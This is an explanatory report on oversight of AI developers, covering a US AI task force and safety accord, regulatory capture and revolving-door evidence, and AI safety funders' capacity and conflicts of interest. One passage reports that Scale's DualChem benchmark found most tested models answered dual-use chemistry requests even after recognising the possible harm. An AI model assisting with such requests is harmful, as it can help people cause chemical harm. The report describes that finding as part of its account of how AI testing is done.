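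The force's charter reportedly gives it 120 days to write a report on AI risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the effects of excessive regulation (Hindustan Times). The force will also examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. Such a law could give the testing centre information that companies now provide only voluntarily. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement, or later if they began when Trump formally established the force. There was no sign of it by early December.

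The force has meanwhile worked on the voluntary safety accord that six technology companies signed in September. Its members met the companies on 3 December, and the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board-level review by 31 January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The White House also said that officials and companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be correct, but the government repeated it alongside the companies whose discoveries it had assessed, and outside cryptographers can't check it without a technical report.

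### How industry can influence its overseers

Regulatory capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees instead of the public's. Lobbying is the most familiar way this happens. A company can argue against a rule or persuade officials to spend their time on a different problem. Lobbyists usually want oversight that their company can accept, which does not always mean weaker oversight. OpenAI, for example, supported the testing centre.

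Dependence on company expertise is harder to avoid. In October the centre's partner Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that measures how much a model helps with requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified the possible harm. This gave a small government office a useful test that it might have struggled to build alone. But Scale sells data and services to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. Nothing suggests that these ties affected DualChem, but if a partner with such ties left out a question that would embarrass its customers, the office might not know enough chemistry to notice.

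Influence can also come from a shared outlook. The law professor James Kwak called this "cultural capture" and argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, admire or know socially. AI testers and developers often studied at the same universities and have friends in common. Both groups may come to believe that delaying a dangerous model is pointless because a rival will build one anyway. An official who believes this may go easy on a company without expecting anything in return.

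Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts how industry influences American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation or too much emphasis on some goals at the expense of others. Their opinions provide a useful list of things to look for, but the researchers didn't measure whether industry had changed any particular decision. The interviews also predate most current testing arrangements.

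### When two supervisors rated the same bank

Measuring capture is difficult because an inspector who gives good ratings may be lenient or may have better firms to inspect. American banking law offers a way to tell the difference, because many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both use the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). A single bank could get a 2 from the state, a 3 from the federal examiners and another 2 from the state by chance. But if this happens across hundreds of banks, the difference almost certainly comes from the examiners, because banks don't get weaker each time a federal exam is due.

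*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) used this rotation to compare federal and state bank examiners. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed the downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital under federal examiners. More banks failed in states where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones.

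Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient to protect their chances of a job in banking. The examiners seem to have worried more about the local economy, where a strict rating can mean fewer loans to businesses, and some had fewer resources. An overseer can therefore be too lenient because of its employer's priorities, even without a bribe or job offer.

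This probably carries over to AI, though the size of the effect may not. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the testing centre to another department because growth and safety can conflict. But a department of energy or defence would have its own reasons to want powerful models. The bank study suggests that a better check would be for two bodies with different employers to assess the same model and compare their verdicts. The American and British institutes have already tested some of the same models. They would have to write down their conclusions separately before comparing them, because a jointly written text can hide a disagreement.

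### Do future jobs make officials softer?

Patent examiners often leave to work for law firms that file patent applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Other inventors cited these patents less often, which suggests that the patents were worse and that examiners weren't simply joining firms with better applications.

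Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to behave differently. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan and colleagues followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts. Overall, lawyers who later left for private law firms had pursued their cases more aggressively, which suggests they were showing future employers their skill. The study also found some evidence of the opposite among lawyers in Washington. It can't fully rule out that able lawyers win more cases and get more job offers regardless of their career plans.

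The difference may lie in what the next employer wants. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who knows how to win such cases, and a tough prosecutor has proved that she can. A firm that files patent applications gains directly when an examiner approves them, but not when the examiner finds a good reason to refuse one.

The hope of a job at an AI company could give testers reason to search harder for flaws or to go easier on the company. A developer that hires people to find flaws in its own models should want the tester who broke its safeguards last year, so a tester who hopes for that job has reason to search hard. One who hopes to manage the company's relations with governments may have more to gain from being pleasant. The same person could even look harder for flaws and then describe them more gently. Nobody has measured this for AI evaluators, and there are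 so few of them that it would be hard to tell a general pattern from differences between individuals.

### Former laboratory staff in government

Officials who used to work for a developer, such as Paul Christiano and Collin Burns, know things about their old company that an outsider might need months to learn.

Former employees may also bring loyalties to their old company. They may still hold shares in it, trust old colleagues too readily, or hope to return. The studies of patent examiners and SEC lawyers concern people leaving government, so they offer evidence on the hope of returning but little on trust in old colleagues. Loyalty could also make a tester unfair to a rival. A former Anthropic employee who is too easy on Anthropic or too hard on OpenAI would distort the comparison between the two companies.

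Old grievances can also bias evaluators. People often leave AI companies over disagreements about safety, and they may search harder for problems than anyone else but be reluctant to believe that the company has improved. Knowing only where someone used to work therefore tells us little about which way they lean. Keeping former staff away from their old company's models would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but would also waste their best knowledge. As a compromise, a former employee could suggest tests and explain how the company works, while a colleague without those ties runs the tests and writes the conclusions.

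### Laws, disclosure and waiting periods

Parliament or Congress can protect an evaluator by writing its job into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House of Representatives in the summer, would do this for the US centre and authorise up to $20 million for it, according to Transformer. This would make it harder for a future administration to close the centre or change its purpose, but wouldn't by itself stop officials from underfunding it or preventing it from speaking publicly.

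Congress created the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to judge new weapons independently and requires it to put its annual reports online. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office, which lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. The office later removed all its reports from public view, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to work out American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The duty to publish evidently didn't guarantee publication, but it did give members of Congress a specific legal breach to complain about, which Budd didn't have when he wrote about CAISI.

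Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's economic forecasts, has stronger protection. A 2011 law gives it "complete discretion" over how it does its job, and the finance minister needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its head. It depends on government departments for data, yet it regularly publishes forecasts that ministers dislike. A similar law could protect an AI evaluator, though the evaluator's findings will more often contain secrets that could help an attacker.

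A law requiring evaluators to publish AI test results would therefore need to let officials keep some details secret without letting them hide everything. It could require a short public verdict within, say, 60 days of each test and let the evaluator send dangerous details only to legislators with security clearance. It could also require the evaluator to publish how many tests it had finished, so that legislators could ask about any test without a published verdict.

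Disclosing interests takes little effort, and an evaluator should at least know which of its staff own shares in a company they test. But disclosure can also make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the volunteers didn't discount their advice enough. This was a laboratory game with small sums, but it suggests that an evaluator should act on a disclosed conflict, for instance by making the employee sell the shares or assigning a different tester.

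Waiting periods are meant to limit the influence of future job prospects on officials. American law bars a senior bank examiner from working for a bank for a year after leaving government if she was in charge of examining it for at least two months of her final year. The rules are looser for most other federal officials, who may join a company they dealt with but may not represent it before the government on the particular matters they handled.

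There is some evidence that officials care about limits on their later employment. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) studied federal post-employment restrictions that apply only above a certain salary. Unusually many officials earned just below that salary, apparently giving up pay to avoid the restrictions. Those officials also produced fewer rules, and their rules cost industry less. A waiting period for AI testers should therefore depend on what they worked on, since a salary threshold is easy to stay under.

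Only a few companies build frontier models, so a government tester who has worked on models from all of them could be shut out of most of the best jobs in her field for a year. That prospect might deter her from joining the government in the first place. The government could pay her during that year, or assign her to only one or two developers so that she could still join the others. The second option is cheaper, but she would know less about how the companies' models compare.

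## Do AI safety funders have time to understand the work they pay for?

Private funders are short of staff. The money available for AI safety has grown much faster than the number of people who decide where it goes. Funders probably have enough time to judge an organisation they have funded for years, but they have too little for new ones. Almost nobody has checked how well funders' choices turn out.

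### How a grant gets made

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes a typical grant. An investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues, who decide whether she should continue. If they agree, she asks about the plan, the likely obstacles and what the applicant would do with a larger or smaller grant. This usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Grants that are complex or cover several years usually take four to six months.

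Next, the investigator writes up the case for the grant, and her managers normally decide within two weeks. The body that holds the money, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, then does its own legal checks, but it approves more than 99.5% of the grants that reach it, so any serious doubt has to come up earlier. After the money arrives, the investigator usually contacts the grantee every six months, by phone or with a form. Most grantees never have to write a formal report.

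The investigator has to judge both the project and the people. Much of her information comes from the applicant, who has a reason to exaggerate, so she also asks the applicant's former colleagues and outside experts, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. (80,000 Hours is a careers charity that gets most of its funding from Coefficient.) AI safety grantmakers calculate less than funders in some other fields and rely more on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. One grantmaker looks for the fact that would lead him to reject a proposal fastest, so that he can spend his time on stronger ones.

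Coefficient Giving has sped up its grantmaking. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and Coefficient approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician with a Fields Medal, is setting up the institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. Twelve days is enough time to check a famous scientist's reputation but not to find out whether he can run an institute, though six months of interviews might not have answered that either. The $10 million is an initial grant, so Coefficient can see how the institute does before giving more.

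When Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, it sometimes decided within a week on a grant that was small, urgent or for an organisation it knew well, while its largest investigations took six to nine months or more. Waiting can also mean losing the chance to fund a project. 80,000 Hours describes a grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and the Coefficient grantmaker Catherine Brewer thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if her team had moved more slowly.

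### Designing a project and finding someone to run it

In passive grantmaking, a funder chooses among applications from people who have already spotted a problem, planned a response and volunteered to carry it out. In active grantmaking, the funder looks for work that nobody is doing, sketches an organisation that could do it, recruits a founder and helps the founder get started. Coefficient has moved towards active grantmaking, and closed an open call for proposals to free up staff for it.

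Active grantmaking requires more contextual understanding than judging applications. To judge an application, the investigator needs to know whether the plan is sound and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. To invent a project, she also needs to know why nobody has started it already, which might be because it's a bad idea, and to consider what the founder would otherwise have done. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI. The grant's full effect includes whatever UK AISI lost when he left.

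The funder also loses an independent check, because it is now judging its own idea. A founder may find it hard to tell the grantmaker who recruited them that the plan isn't working. 80,000 Hours warns that applicants can take even a passing suggestion as a condition of the grant. So a colleague who didn't help design the project should decide whether to renew the grant.

Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, proposes that some people specialise in finding gaps and designing projects, so that grantmakers only have to judge whether a particular person could carry out a particular plan. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, already pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, even if the author doesn't want to run the project. Dividing the work this way would save grantmakers time, although a founder who didn't design the plan may be slower to see what is wrong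 with it.

### How much money each person handles

Rough public estimates from August 2026 let us calculate each funder's expected AI safety giving for the year per staff member working on it. Longview Philanthropy advises large donors. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss non-profit that makes grants and investments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) directs money from Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype.

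| Funder | Expected AI safety money in 2026 | Staff | Money per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 70 | $14 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million | 13 | $27 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 2 | $125 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million | 8 | $12.5 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | 8 | $4 million |

Some of these inputs are little better than guesses. Coefficient's figure is fairly solid, because it matches the funder's own forecast. Its total for 2025 is less clear. Coefficient's own update gives $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field, but it gave 80,000 Hours a figure of over $400 million, which may include more policy work. The Longview estimate is twice the growth in the total on its website during the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130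 million of grants and plans to give $1 billion across all causes, so $250 million for AI safety is a guess. Because the foundation had only two staff, hiring two more would halve its figure in the last column.

Money per employee is also a poor measure of how closely anyone looks at a grant. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in her first year. Coefficient's AI safety grants averaged about $1.8 million in 2025, based on the estimate of $400 million across 226 grants. At that size, she would make about 17 grants. If she worked 46 weeks a year and spent a third of her time on hiring, strategy and advice, she would have less than two weeks for each grant, and she would also have to review the proposals she rejects in that time. If she instead made three grants of $10 million, she would have about ten weeks for each.

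Coefficient is making more large grants. Three recent ones, to Resolution, Redwood Research and the research group Epoch AI, add up to about $300 million, and it had already been funding Epoch for four years. Its staff have time to study a few decisions like these properly. Small, unfamiliar projects are more likely to get a hurried look or none.

### Is there really a shortage of grantmakers?

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) argued that Coefficient had more money than its staff could responsibly give away. Muehlhauser wrote that if it hired one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have directed would usually go unspent for another year.

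The blogger Scott Alexander didn't see how this could be true. In a comment under Muehlhauser's post on 17 May, he named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could put another $10 million to good use. He also pointed to SFF, which temporarily hires people, sometimes including him, to recommend grants. They study the applicants for a month or two and then move millions of dollars, mostly on the common-sense view that an organisation seems good and short of money. Alexander asked why Coefficient can't do the same if this works, and whether SFF should stop if it's harder than it looks.

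Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It may want funders other than Coefficient, or have found new uses for money since its last grant. Its extra projects may be worthwhile but less so than Coefficient's other options. Or it may be waiting in the queue because nobody has had time to look at it. He added that he knew of private information that counted against some of SFF's choices, and wondered whether people with more time would have made them. Most of the new staff's time on his team would in any case go into strategy and active grantmaking, which takes far longer than responding to applications. (Another commenter noted that Coefficient had funded nearly all of Alexander's five organisations, most of them within the past year.)

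A month may be enough time to assess some grants and not others, a possibility Alexander's dilemma leaves out. METR has published its work for years and several funders know it well, so a temporary recommender can learn a lot about it in a few days. An organisation that doesn't exist yet has no past work to study. Coefficient's shortage of staff is therefore a good explanation for why it creates few new organisations, but a weaker excuse for leaving money unspent when well-known organisations could use it.

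An invented example shows when a quick look is good enough. Suppose every grant is $1 million, a good grant produces $3 million of benefit, and a bad one produces nothing. With two weeks of study, 60% of the grants a funder chooses are good, and with two months, 75% are. The funder has 12 months of staff time.

- With quick studies it can make 24 grants. Each produces $1.8 million on average, so the total gain after subtracting the cost is 24 × 0.8 = $19.2 million.
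- With long studies it can make 6 grants. Each produces $2.25 million, and the total gain is 6 × 1.25 = $7.5 million.

The quick funder does better, despite making more mistakes, because it reaches far more good projects. If the funder had only $6 million to give, the quick method would gain $4.8 million, less than the slow method would. Advice that suited AI safety funders when they had little money may therefore be wrong now.

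The result also changes if bad grants do harm, for instance by discrediting a good idea or provoking a political backlash. Once each bad grant does more than about $1.4 million of damage, the slow method is better again, even with plenty of money. The slow method therefore matters more for lobbying campaigns than for research fellowships.

Other commenters doubted that there was a shortage. One roughly estimated that there were 28 full-time AI safety workers for every grantmaker, which didn't seem like a heavy load. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that this ignored people who could join the field if somebody funded them. Another commenter posted a rejection email showing that Coefficient had received over 1,500 applications for the advertised jobs. Muehlhauser said Coefficient sometimes leaves jobs unfilled because too few candidates meet its standard, and managers have little time to train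 those who don't. Coefficient is therefore as short of managers as of grantmakers, and could ease the shortage by promoting or hiring more managers.

The most useful objection was that nobody had shown how well active grantmaking works. If most founders recruited by funders fail, hiring more people to recruit founders is a poor use of talent. Coefficient can point to successes, but it also knows about failures that outsiders mostly don't know about.

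An easier improvement would be for funders to tell each other why they didn't fund an applicant. An SFF recommender can't tell whether Coefficient passed over someone because of a bad reference or because it never opened the proposal. Some proposals reach a second funder because the first one found a flaw, so a recommender who doesn't know which ones these are will pick too many bad ones. One commenter suggested that Coefficient share its reasons with SFF. Coefficient would have to leave out anything it was told in confidence, but even saying that it hadn't had time to read a proposal would help.

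### Can researchers judge a lobbying group?

Having time doesn't help a grantmaker much if they don't know the field. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, ran out of money in 2025 after several of the main funders turned it down. Its director then went through the public biographies of grant staff at five funders. Counting people with mixed experience as fractions, he found the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 political advocates. He argued that researchers were funding other researchers because they understood and liked that kind of work.

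He also complained that the funders had no written system for scoring AI policy grants. In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy doubted his group's "political aptitudes" and lobbying record but gave no scores or benchmarks. One SFF recommender admitted that they were not a Washington insider and mainly deferred to people who were.

The director sent the funders a draft. He says they corrected some facts but didn't answer the main criticisms. One grantmaker, however, defended the lack of targets, arguing that a group rewarded for meetings with Congress would arrange hundreds of useless ones. The director replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and overrule the total score whenever it made no sense. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, has its managers score applications from −5 to +5, but each manager decides what the scores mean.

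Funders write down more than they show applicants. Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far* says that its investigators fill in a formal template for each grant. Coefficient has also published general criteria for policy grants and recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. The director was hardly neutral, and his count can't show that the funders were wrong about his group. But a lobbyist's claim to have changed a bill is very hard to check without knowing the people who wrote the bill, whereas a researcher can read a paper and judge it for herself.

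The best evidence on whether specialists favour their own field comes from American medical research. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) studied the committees that judge applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Li treated a committee member as close to an applicant's work if the member had cited it. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones, so she compared similar applicants who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones among them. She judged the quality of each application, including those the NIH had rejected, by the published research connected to it.

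Reviewers were better at telling good projects from bad ones in their own area, but they also favoured that area regardless of quality. The benefit of their knowledge was at least as large as the harm from their bias. Excluding every reviewer with a connection to the work could therefore make the choices worse.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites an experiment that found the opposite bias. The reviewers didn't know who had applied, and they were harsher on proposals close to their own work. People may be strict about ideas in a field they know but generous to applicants they know, and AI safety grantmakers nearly always know who is applying.

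Li's result supports the director's explanation but only part of his remedy. It suggests that researchers on grant teams favour research but choose better among research projects than outsiders would. Advocates on the same teams would presumably favour advocacy and choose better among advocacy groups. A funder needs both researchers and advocates, but Li's study doesn't help it decide how to divide money between research and advocacy. The study also doesn't cover people who never apply. Li points out in Love's *When the Experts Are Biased* that a researcher who expects the NIH to be biased against her field may put less effort into her work.

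### What grantees notice

Grantees are well placed to say whether a funder understands them, provided that answering doesn't put their funding at risk. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American non-profit, surveys them confidentially on behalf of foundations. Its 2017 report, *Relationships Matter*, found that grantees' relationships with a funder depended heavily on how well they thought it understood their organisation and the conditions they worked in. An earlier article, *Luck of the Draw* (2007), found that grantees' experiences differed more within foundations than between them, so it matters a great deal which programme officer a grantee gets.

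In these surveys, grantees who recently got a new officer also tend to rate their funder lower. This may be because the previous officer's knowledge left with her, but new officers may also ask more awkward questions. Grantee satisfaction is an imperfect measure of an officer's judgement, since an officer who understands an organisation well could get a low rating for telling it that it is failing.

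The surveys would still be useful in AI safety because they can reveal neglect. If half of a funder's grantees said nobody had asked them a serious question about their work in the past year, the funder would know that its six-monthly calls weren't enough.

### Ways to judge better with few staff

SFF has several recommenders judge the same applicants. Each recommender first states how valuable a grant to each applicant would be, and how quickly that value would fall as the applicant got more money. Software then allocates the money in small steps, with recommenders taking turns to fund whichever applicant they value most at that point. They can discuss the results and change their minds, and Tallinn makes the final decision.

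This differs from averaging. Suppose one recommender gives project A a 9 and another gives it a 2, while both give project B a 6. B has the higher average, 6 to 5.5, but under SFF's method the first recommender can still put her share into A. That makes use of her knowledge if she is the only one who has worked in that field, but if she is the only one who missed a flaw, it funds a mistake the others would have stopped.

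There is good evidence that one reviewer isn't enough. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications in a simulated review, and found that reviewers of the same application hardly agreed at all. When opinions vary so much, a single reviewer's verdict depends largely on luck. Coefficient's move towards requiring fewer approvals per grant therefore has a drawback, though a second person who only reads the investigator's write-up is hardly an independent reviewer. No public study shows whether SFF's grants turn out better than those of other funders.

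Regranting lets people outside the funder choose the grants. The platform Manifund gives budgets to regrantors chosen for their expertise in a field. They can write a proposal on a recipient's behalf, according to Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*. In 2025, Manifund made 234 grants averaging roughly $26,000, with about one full-time employee. Regrantors can notice a promising student or a half-finished tool that would never reach a large foundation. Li's study suggests they will also judge work in their own area too favorably. There are no systematic data on how the grants turned out, but Manifund publishes its decisions, so an outsider could collect such data.

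Another way to save time is to make a small grant quickly and study the result instead of the proposal. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student summer programme whose first cohort had five fellows. It became MATS, which now trains around 100 researchers at a time. No investigation in 2019 could have established that it would. But people remember MATS because it succeeded, so we can't tell from this example how many similar grants failed.

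The economist Tyler Cowen and others started Fast Grants, the best-known fast funder, in April 2020. It promised COVID researchers a decision within 48 hours. In a later survey, 64% of the recipients who answered said that their work wouldn't have happened without the grant. This is evidence about outcomes, but it comes from people with reason to be grateful for the grant, and there is no comparison group. It also covers only whether the money made a difference, so it doesn't show whether the work was good.

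Small grants save time only if someone reviews them afterwards. Coefficient Giving's farm-animal team makes "experimental" grants of up to $300,000 without asking for a budget, according to *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*. The team checks in once, and the grants can't be renewed. Follow-up should matter more in AI safety, because a larger second grant ought to depend on it.

The evidence for written criteria is better, but indirect. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, studied more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that a better score from an expert panel was associated with more influential research, even among applicants with similar track records. Grants scored one standard deviation worse had about 15% fewer citations. The study doesn't show how much of this came from the written criteria and how much from the experts, and AI policy has no equivalent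 of citations to check the scores against.

The remaining remedy is for funders to publish how past grants went. The independent researcher Nuño Sempere did this for 23 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from 2018 and 2019. He judged that about half had gone as well as expected or better, and he found too little information to judge about a quarter. This is one person's opinion of a small sample, but it is some of the only outcome data on AI safety grants. Funders could do this much more easily because they can ask the grantees.

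Coefficient has the start of a better approach, since its investigators attach predictions to many grants, such as a 70% chance that a project hires two researchers within a year. In 2022 it reported on more than 700 predictions that had come due. Events that staff considered 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, so staff judged their own uncertainty well. But overall, their predictions were only somewhat more accurate than answering 50% every time. The predictions covered all of Coefficient's causes, not just AI safety, and were made before the rush of 2026.

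Coefficient could now test whether shorter investigations lead to worse grants. For grants below, say, $500,000, it could choose at random which get two weeks of study and which get two months, then have someone who doesn't know which were which judge the results two years later. It would need a few hundred grants to detect anything but a large effect, and it makes more than 200 AI safety grants a year.

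## Do funders' own interests affect what they fund and what they hear?

A funder can spend months on a grant and still learn little if the people who know what is going wrong have a reason to keep quiet. AI safety organisations depend heavily on a few funders, and more of the money is starting to come from people and foundations that own part of an AI company. Both could plausibly distort what funders hear and support, but there is little proof that either has changed a particular grant. The best-documented case is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which is still hard to judge.

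### Why grantees keep bad news to themselves

Suppose a research group discovers that its main method doesn't work. If it tells its funder, the funder may help it find a better one, which we can value at 5% of the group's annual budget. But telling the funder raises the chance of losing the grant by 10 percentage points. If the funder supplies 20% of the budget, the expected loss is 2% of the budget (10% × 20%), which is less than the help is worth, so the group gains by speaking up. If the funder supplies 80%, the expected loss is 8%, and the group does better by saying nothing.

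A group has a reason to be honest with its funder, because the funder might find out anyway. But if the largest funder withdraws, smaller funders may take that as a verdict on the group and leave too. A dominant funder also has fewer people it can ask about the group, because many people who know its work depend on the same money. Once applicants learn which ideas the funder likes, they describe their plans in those terms, so the funder may come to believe that the whole field agrees with it.

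Coefficient Giving knows about some of these dangers. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in his 2025 letter against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" and praised their local knowledge. Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures, so a dollar from another funder can allow Good Ventures to give about one more. Relying less on one funder should make those grantees less afraid of losing a grant, though this doesn't show that they speak more freely.

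### How much of the money comes from one funder?

The August estimates for Coefficient, Longview, the OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic and SFF total $1.73 billion for 2026, and Coefficient's $1 billion is 58% of that. Another edition of the estimates, published by Manifund, puts Longview at $200 million instead of $350 million, which would raise Coefficient's share to 63%. Including smaller funders would lower that share. The estimates probably don't support a more precise figure than "more than half".

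The total may also count some money twice, because funders give to each other. Suppose Coefficient gave $100 million to another fund on the list, which then passed it on to researchers. The real total would then be $1.63 billion. Coefficient's share would be 61% if we credit the $100 million to Coefficient, but 55% if we credit it to the fund that chose the researchers. The higher figure is better for estimating what would happen if Coefficient ran out of money, and the lower one for estimating how many projects depend on its judgement.

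Coefficient Giving isn't clearly becoming less dominant. It says it committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

### Donors who own part of an AI company

The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that it owns 26% of OpenAI, and that this stake accounts for much of its wealth, then about $130 billion on paper. If OpenAI lost a tenth of its value, the foundation would lose about $13 billion, roughly 50 times what it might spend on AI safety this year. That gives it a strong financial reason not to fund a campaign that might slow OpenAI down. Its early grants included a $40.5 million round for non-profits working on civic engagement and workforce training. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called this "embarrassingly small" given OpenAI's resources.

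Much more money may come from Anthropic, which began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) examines the company's charitable commitments, which the table values at the 23 November closing price of $87.64 a share.

| Source | Rough value | How firm the commitment is | When the money can move |
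|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but it owns the fund | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $70 billion | Final once the shares are in a donor-advised fund | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Not legally binding | Up to a year after the listing |

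A donor-advised fund is an account for charitable gifts. The donor can't take the money back, but the law sets no deadline for it to reach a working charity. The Public Benefit Fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which makes it less independent than its name suggests. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose this structure over an ordinary charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. Anthropic has not yet published details of how it will govern the fund.

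Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. This stops it from buying political influence with the shares, but also from using them to fund lobbying for stricter AI laws.

Anthropic's giving so far is small by comparison. It has pledged $50 million to a fund for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other local causes. It has also promised $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that helps non-profits use AI.

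Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Several news outlets assumed that the money could support election campaigns, but Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that the gift came with a restriction against this, which neither side had disclosed.

The founders will also keep running the company. Together they will control 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters, including the election of some directors (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). A safety group that takes their money could easily end up criticising decisions its own donors made.

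### Would they pay for work that hurts the company?

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes her and predicts that groups like hers will get little of the employees' money, while groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible may get a lot.

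Elmore's accusation is weak evidence of a financial motive, because Coefficient could have rejected her group for other reasons. Coefficient's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, did invest early in Anthropic. A spokesperson said they moved their stake into an undisclosed non-profit last year to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If that non-profit still holds the shares, a rise in Anthropic's value may increase their charitable budget.

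Anthropic's staff might refuse to fund PauseAI even if their shares were worthless. Many of them presumably joined because they think it's better to build powerful AI carefully than to leave it to others. Selling the shares would remove a financial motive but wouldn't change that belief, so groups that want to stop AI development would need donors who agree with them.

Medical research shows that a sponsor's interests can affect what studies report. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers and found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were about 27% more likely to report that the product worked. These companies were paying for studies of their own products and often helped design the studies. An Anthropic engineer who donates to a safety charity has much less control over its work, so the effect is probably smaller.

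SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk, may be a counterexample. According to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round, yet SaferAI has issued three downgrades. The newsletter still objects to the arrangement and says SaferAI has published no policy on conflicts of interest.

The organisations that receive such money follow different rules. METR told Transformer that it takes no donations from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned some donations down. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI developers. In March, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from developers' staff. Evaluators like METR still need developers to give them access, so refusing money doesn't make them fully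 independent.

### The grant that put a funder on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in response. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

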